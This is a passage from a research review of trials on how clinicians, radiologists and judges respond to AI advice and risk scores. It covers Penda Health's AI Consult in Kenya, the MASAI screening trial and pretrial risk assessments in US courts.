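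Other studies had similar results. Chanda's doctors gave up a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong, even though they had all recorded an answer before seeing CORA's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Recording a first opinion does let a hospital see when people change their minds, which may be a better reason for requiring it.

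Forced pauses have worked better, at least with lay people. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 participants were asked how to make meals healthier. Some had to wait for the AI system's suggestion, request it or decide for themselves first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Perhaps such pauses help people who would otherwise not think the problem through, and do less for radiologists who have already studied the image.

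The evidence on explanations conflicts. When Pesapane and colleagues added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI system, radiologists followed wrong ratings half as often. They did so in about 18% of cases when they saw the rating first and 17% when they saw it second. But in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

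Practice may explain part of Pesapane's result, because the radiologists used heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same images. The way the researchers created the errors may matter more. They altered the system's rating, but the heatmap presumably still showed what had led to the original rating, so an attentive radiologist could notice the mismatch. When a real system makes a mistake, its heatmap will often reflect the same mistake. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

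Showing doctors the AI's uncertainty has produced the most encouraging result, though with a similar weakness. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

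The traffic light averaged the outputs of three language models from different families, so the doctors were in effect getting three more opinions. Other models can often detect errors that researchers plant, but they will be less useful for catching mistakes that language models tend to share. A clinic would pay for extra model answers on every case, but the doctor could read the result at a glance. Before adopting the system, the clinic should check how often a red light makes doctors reject correct advice.

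Experience and training seem to help somewhat. Senior radiologists resisted wrong ratings better than junior ones in both mammography experiments that compared them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI system, but notes that this can also mean ignoring good advice. Training may work better if it teaches people which tasks to give the software. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), a field trial with Pakistani judges, found that training on a specific assistant moved judges away from asking it open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more effort to verify.

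Most of these medical experiments used planted cases for measurement, but none tested them as a remedy. A hospital could use them for both purposes by showing radiologists afterwards which wrong ratings they had followed. It would need to keep the planted errors out of real patients' records, and radiologists would spend some of their time on cases that don't directly help any patient.

### What the laboratory leaves out

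Wrong advice is far more common in most of these experiments than in practice. It made up half of the recommendations that the misled doctors in Pakistan received. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists used a system that made its own mistakes. The system was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist adopted the error and became less accurate. That is 0.2% of all observations but a tenth of those in which the system was wrong. A hospital needs the first figure to estimate how many patients are at risk and the second to judge how well its pathologists catch errors.

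Participants who notice a few errors may become suspicious of the advice, so an experiment in which the software often errs may underestimate how readily people follow software that is nearly always right. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more responsive to recommendations as they see them in more cases. If real judges behave this way, an experiment that gives advice in half of the cases will also underestimate its influence in a court that gives it in every case.

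People judging a real patient or defendant might check the software's advice more carefully, or they might follow it because departing from it is harder to defend. A heavy workload probably increases anchoring, since time pressure did so in *Stuck on Suggestions*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models use written cases, whereas a doctor with a real patient must also decide what to ask. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, AI assistance left no detectable pattern in doctors' notes, which suggests that they weren't simply copying its assessments.

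Habits are even harder to study in a laboratory. The doctors in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes, and Pesapane's radiologists came back for three rounds over a few months. Neither period is long enough to show whether a radiologist who has seen the software be right for a year still looks carefully at a scan the software has not marked.

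## Trials of AI that checks health workers' decisions

Field trials can show whether patients do better when software checks the people treating them. The largest trials of language models for this purpose took place at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and diagnoses and prescribes without a physician. One officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), she describes getting a yellow alert from the AI Consult tool to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

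### How AI Consult checks a visit

A check starts when the clinician fills in one of five fields of the electronic record (the main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moves on. The software sends what the clinician has recorded so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model responds in under three seconds on average.

The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow bell they can ignore, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge. If they change the plan, the tool checks the record again, and the colour may improve.

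Penda experimented with the timing of the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Penda set the thresholds by writing examples of red, yellow and green cases into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Penda relaxed the threshold for incomplete histories and, in response to clinicians' feedback, stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do. At the start of the 2025 study, at least one field was still red when first checked in about 45% of visits. That is a high rate for a tool meant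 to interrupt only when necessary, though many of the alerts may have been justified.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The results for the main period, from March onwards, were:

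| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

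Random disagreement between raters usually hides an effect instead of creating one. It would be a more serious problem if raters rewarded complete notes, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Clinicians had revised their notes in response to feedback from one language model, and a similar model then rated them more favorably. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

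Getting clinicians to act on the software's alerts also took considerable work by management. Penda ran the software silently for clinicians without access, to compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians with the tool often didn't see the alerts or didn't act on them. Penda then made the tool more reliable, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

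Managers could now see who ignored AI Consult, so it was no longer just a private reminder. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also rewards them for giving in to wrong alerts, much as Chinese judges have a reason to give in to deviation alerts. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so the risk was probably modest, but the same ranking could do harm at a clinic with worse software.

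The share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. This supports the idea that clinicians learned from the warnings, though they may also have learned which phrases avoid triggering them. For some alerts, the two kinds of learning are much the same, since a clinician who starts recording every patient's temperature has to take it. The opposite risk, deskilling, would probably take more than 11 weeks to appear.

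### Two deaths during the rollout

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five about patients whose clinicians lacked AI Consult and seven about patients whose clinicians had it. Each group included one death.

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The silent version of AI Consult had produced several red alerts with advice to examine the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician couldn't see them. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. The infant's death came early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings.

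Korom and colleagues think both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. That is plausible, since the advice matched the danger in each case. But reviewers who know that a patient died will find a warning more convincing than a busy clinician would have, especially when the tool gives red alerts in nearly half of all visits.

The tool failed to prevent harm in three of the seven safety reports from the group that had it. In one, it did not suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which its advice created a new risk. However, safety reports depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it, so they could miss harm that nobody linked to the tool.

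OpenAI funded this study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Penda's staff also had a stake in the tool's success. These interests were a good reason to run a more independent trial, though they don't make the results wrong.

### No clear difference for patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Agweyu and colleagues say that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research, and that two of them hold stock options in Penda.

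The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians from an independent panel judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

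The raw and adjusted figures probably point in different directions because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where AI users saw most of the patients, the tool will look worse than it is. An example with two invented clinics shows how this works:

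| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse in the combined figures, because most AI patients attend the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Differences between clinicians can have the same effect, since a few with unusually sick patients could noticeably change a total of about 100 failures.

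In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but the support is weaker than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted figure is still the better guide, and corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Serious events were too rare to support a conclusion. Seventeen patients treated without the tool and 14 treated with it died or went to hospital, and reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool.

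AI Consult may be worth having even if the benefit is small. The model costs four cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8, not counting software maintenance and coaching for clinicians. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper drugs.

### Good alerts and weak responses

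The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered only 284 of the clinicians' decisions justified and the other 716 unjustified. Clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases, so at least half of the partial responses must have been unjustified. A partial response might be stopping an unnecessary antibiotic without ordering the test that the tool recommended. The main obstacle was therefore probably how clinicians responded to the advice, not its quality. A newer model than GPT-4o would give better advice, but nine in ten alerts were already appropriate, so it could help little unless clinicians also acted on more of them.

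Health workers may have good reasons to ignore appropriate advice. Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool's recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong the rest. Her team may see five or six patients an hour, and following a sensible but minor suggestion takes time from the next patient. The panel had the written record but couldn't see how many patients were waiting.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the older version, which clinicians had to open with a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice.

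This comparison is misleading as evidence that clinicians preferred bad advice. The researchers found that most cases with major safety concerns involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually meant making a change. Helpful advice was also much more common, so the tool reduced a risk in 118 records, while harmful advice ended up in only 67.

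### Physicians who examined the same patients

The panels in Kenya judged clinicians' decisions from what the clinicians had written. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), the judge had also examined the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers each drafted care plans, received comments from a language model and revised their plans. A physician then examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which one had been revised after the AI's comments.

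This design has a big advantage over the Kenyan trial because each patient has a plan made with AI and one made without it, so differences between clinics or patients can't distort the comparison. However, nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study can't measure the effect on patients' health.

After receiving the model's advice, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But physicians who reviewed the plans found errors in 64% of the original ones, and the advice reduced this by only about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often (36% instead of 38%) but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

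Three academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients. They judged that 63% of plans had errors without AI and 48% had errors with it. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the figures at 93% and 90%. The researchers had chosen patients whose original plans looked especially harmful, or for whom AI seemed to make a big difference, so these figures don't describe typical patients. Part of the disagreement may also be due to chance, because there were so few patients.

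Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more for them, and the academic reviewers gave this more credit than the physicians on site did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the reviewers, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. The physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. A person with high blood pressure can feel well for years before having a stroke, so the reviewers could have been right that these patients needed more care even if the physicians were right that the advice would achieve little.

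The researchers used laboratory tests to check patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia, so the results did not depend on either group. The model's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which would save money in normal practice. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions hardly changed.

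Sensible advice can go wrong, as it did in one malaria case. The model's advice to a health worker was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient happened to have malaria, so the drug would have helped.

To find out why the advice helped so little, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the physician's own plan. The advice included an average of 3.8 recommended changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers were barely better than chance at choosing between them, following 37% of the recommendations that brought them closer and 34% of those that moved them further away.

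When health workers followed general advice, such as what to tell the patient, 75% of the changes moved their plans towards the physician's, compared with only 43% when they followed advice on laboratory tests. The physician's plan isn't always right, so some of the recommendations counted as wrong may have been good. Still, the health workers clearly did not filter the AI's advice as reliably as a human in the loop is supposed to.

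### One reader instead of two in Swedish screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, whereas the safety-net alerts in routine German screening appear only when the software used there detects a possible mistake.

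The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0), according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI-supported group did not have significantly more false alarms.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These cancers are often aggressive, and were either missed at screening or not yet detectable. The researchers had to follow the women for two years to count them.

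Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result narrowly met this criterion, because the upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

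Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening. With AI, they found about 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Standard screening might have found many of them at the next round, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Later rounds could help show how many belong to each group, because cancers found early with AI should be missing from those results.

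Even so, the trial is a good reason to use AI in this way. Radiologists are scarce, and with AI they did much less work while the women's results were at least roughly as good. Laboratory experiments, such as the one by Taib and colleagues, show that radiologists can miss cancers that the software has missed. MASAI suggests that in ordinary screening, where such cases are less common, the cancers that AI helps radiologists find outweigh the ones they miss in this way. The trial can't show that radiologists resist bad advice, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

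### Why records and patients give different answers

The two Kenyan studies may disagree less than they seem to. If AI Consult prevents 13% of treatment errors and treatment failures fall by the same proportion, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or by 2.6 per 1,000 patients. That drop is well within the range consistent with the trial's results.

The trial had no realistic chance of detecting such a small difference. Its designers had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a remarkable effect for an advisory tool. With their other assumptions unchanged, detecting a fall of 13% would take about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 to find a meaningful difference.

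Treatment failures are rare because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of Penda's visits, but only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says that many patients have conditions that get better on their own, so even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may change outcomes very little. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already had high standards and that 14 days may be too short to see some benefits. For example, the infant with the heart defect might have counted as a success after 14 days even if Njeri had sent him home.

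The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect because clinicians without it had learned from it. Clinicians in the same clinic talk to each other, and one told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians who worked without AI Consult during the trial had probably used it for the previous 11 weeks and may have kept the habits they learned.

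But some evidence suggests that the tool improved notes more than care. In the trial, the panel rated diagnoses, treatment plans and the completeness of notes clearly higher with AI Consult. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been rating the model's writing. Measures that depend less on wording changed little. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. These measures cover only a few conditions, some with small numbers of patients, but an effect on care should have been visible in them.

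Neither the software nor a reviewer of the records can notice a symptom that the clinician never recorded. In three of Penda's 12 safety reports, the software could not have helped because the clinician had not recorded the necessary details or the patient had left early. A reviewer who relies on the same notes as the software will tend to agree with it, as Amin and colleagues' model of overlapping information would predict.

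Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the health workers' incomplete notes affected the model's advice by giving it the physician's description of the patient together with the health worker's plan. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but its advice on prescriptions did not change significantly, and it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Incomplete notes therefore explain only part of the model's disagreement with physicians. The researchers couldn't tell whether the physicians' notes were also incomplete or the model interpreted the same facts differently.

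Patients' own reports have a different weakness, which is that patients seem happier when they leave with a prescription, whether or not they need it. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. If a clinician follows AI Consult's advice not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may go to another clinic, and researchers who count such visits will record good care as a failure.

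Researchers could avoid some of these problems without enrolling 139,000 people. They could focus on patients at higher risk of harm, such as infants with a fever or adults with chest pain, because a trial needs fewer patients when bad outcomes are more common. They could also have a physician re-examine a random sample of patients on the same day, as in Nigeria, but after the health worker has decided on treatment. The physician could then correct any serious mistake before the patient goes home.

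## Trials and natural experiments on risk scores given to judges

A judge in the United States who sets bail must decide, often within minutes, whether an arrested person can go home before trial and on what conditions. Under the law, this depends mainly on how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a crime in the meantime. Kentucky has used algorithms to help estimate this risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Courts record whether released defendants come back, so researchers can compare judges' decisions with what happened instead of relying on reviewers' opinions, as many of the medical studies did.

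### From a score to a recommendation

Most risk scores are simple checklists. Their developers find which facts about past defendants were associated with missed court dates or new arrests, and assign points to each fact. Kentucky's 2011 checklist included items such as earlier missed court dates and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in more than 40 US counties, takes its weights from 750,000 past cases. It gives separate scores for missing court, new crime and new violent crime, based on age and criminal history but not on race or gender.

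A score on its own only assists judges, but it becomes a mild form of supervision when lawmakers attach a recommended decision to it and judges must give a reason for departing from that decision. Kentucky did this in June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains that, in practice, a few words such as "flight risk" to a court officer on the phone were enough. A Chinese judge who receives a deviation alert has to do much more.

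The recommendation also reflects a policy choice that data can't settle. Kentucky's judges had been releasing people without money bail in 32% of cases, and the new recommendation called for it in 90%. To match the judges' existing practice, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4. The state chose scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

### The Wisconsin trial

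*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in a real criminal court. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout gave the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they couldn't steer cases into one group.

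In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The judge could ignore the recommendation without explaining why, so the trial's results may not apply in places where judges must explain such decisions.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They counted a decision as correct if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who would behave well on one, or set cash bail for someone who would not. They could not check this directly when a judge set cash bail, because nobody could observe what the person would have done without it.

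Randomisation offers a way round this. Because the two groups were alike, about the same share of people in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was unnecessary. If the judge correctly gave signature bonds to more of them with the PSA, unnecessary bail must have fallen by the same amount. So:

change in errors = change in *M* − change in *B*

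Here *M* is the share of all cases in which the person got a signature bond and misbehaved, and *B* is the share in which the person got one and behaved well. Researchers can observe both. The counts for new crime that Imai and colleagues published show how the method works:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then new crime (*M*) | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (*B*) | 494 | 503 |
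| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

With the PSA, *M* fell from 22.4% to 21.3% and *B* rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so errors fell by just under two percentage points. But the margin of error in this simple comparison is about seven points either way. Using updated data and adjusting for differences between defendants, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crime or violent crime. The trial makes a large improvement unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

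The same judge also decided cases with and without PSA printouts, and may have learned from the printouts which facts the PSA counts. That would hide part of the effect, as with the Penda clinicians who worked without AI Consult.

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated risky. The PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

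### The algorithm without the judge

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every PSA recommendation. They couldn't give an exact answer because in some cases the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. For violent crime, its total error rate was also significantly higher. On that measure, the judge remained the better choice even if a missed violent crime is counted as nearly three times as bad as an unnecessary bail order, but above that ratio the data don't show which is better.

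Much of the algorithm's poor result may come from the cut-off for recommending cash bail. The PSA recommended it in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. Only about one person in 20 committed a new violent crime, so any system that recommends cash bail for a third of defendants will do so unnecessarily most of the time. The PSA could rank people well by risk and still do worse in this comparison because Dane County had set its recommendations too strictly.

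Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a 2024 language model, the same facts about each defendant, and it was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. Today's models are far more capable, but they would still have only about a dozen facts, while the judge also had the police account.

### Kentucky's natural experiment

Kentucky judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the 2011 law, so researchers can use the law to study what a recommendation adds to a score. Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law. Among defendants with low or moderate scores, the share who got lenient bail (release without having to post money) rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

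Albright then compared people just on either side of the cut-off. A person with 13 points got the lenient recommendation and a person with 14 did not, although their risks were nearly the same. After the law, the chance of lenient bail differed by 12.7 percentage points at the cut-off. Before the law, it had already differed by 6.5 percentage points, partly because judges heard "high risk" for one person and "moderate risk" for the other. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

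The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some hadn't done before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail near the cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30–40%. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50%.

Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even for people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these people were low-risk, so the recommendation gave judges almost no new information. Albright argues that it instead protects judges from blame, because a judge who follows it can point to the law if the released person commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess modelled the same effect, which would make judges stricter if the recommendations were strict.

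Other evidence suggests the law did less to reduce incarceration. Releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020). But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that Kentucky's reforms and similar ones in Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. Both findings can be true, because releasing someone without bail keeps them out of jail only if they couldn't have paid it, and judges can become stricter with other defendants. The brief also found that some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

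Judges also followed recommendations more often for some kinds of defendant than for others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research finding that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. This can happen even if the score treats everyone alike. Suppose judges follow a lenient recommendation for 60% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants with the same score. Both groups may benefit, but the gap between their release rates can grow.

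In Virginia, software recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. *Man and machine* reports that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from this advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants. They also found that the advice had less influence over time. Automation bias would suggest the opposite, that judges would rely on the software more as they got used to it.

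### Whose overrides beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for new crime. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. Overall, they released 83% of defendants, almost the same share as the algorithm recommended, so their overrides changed which defendants were released much more than how many.

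To find out whether the overrides were good, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the city had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. This is fairer than the Wisconsin comparison because neither the judge nor the algorithm can look better just by being more lenient.

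The researchers still had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges roughly at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. To make the estimate, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the line to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They repeated this for the defendants below each possible cut-off.

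At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. In the same data, 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges jailed would have committed misconduct less often than those they released, but the margin of error is large enough that this may not be true.

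The difference between good and bad judges seems to be real, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar years of experience. The only background that clearly predicted poor results was a career in the police. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to use in deciding who should be allowed to override the algorithm.

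### Why the effects are modest

*Man and machine*, which reviews this research, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One analysis it cites combined 22 studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. At that ratio, a court that used to jail 40% of defendants would now jail about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Wisconsin trial probably deserves more weight.

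Most of the evidence is against the simplest explanation, that judges ignore the scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without seeing it, a small difference but larger than chance would explain.

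Without seeing the PSA, the judge reached the same answer as it did in 69.9% of cases. Random decisions made at the judge's and the PSA's rates would agree in 57% of cases. This suggests that the judge already knew some of what the score would show, but the two still disagreed about many defendants, so there was room for the PSA to help.

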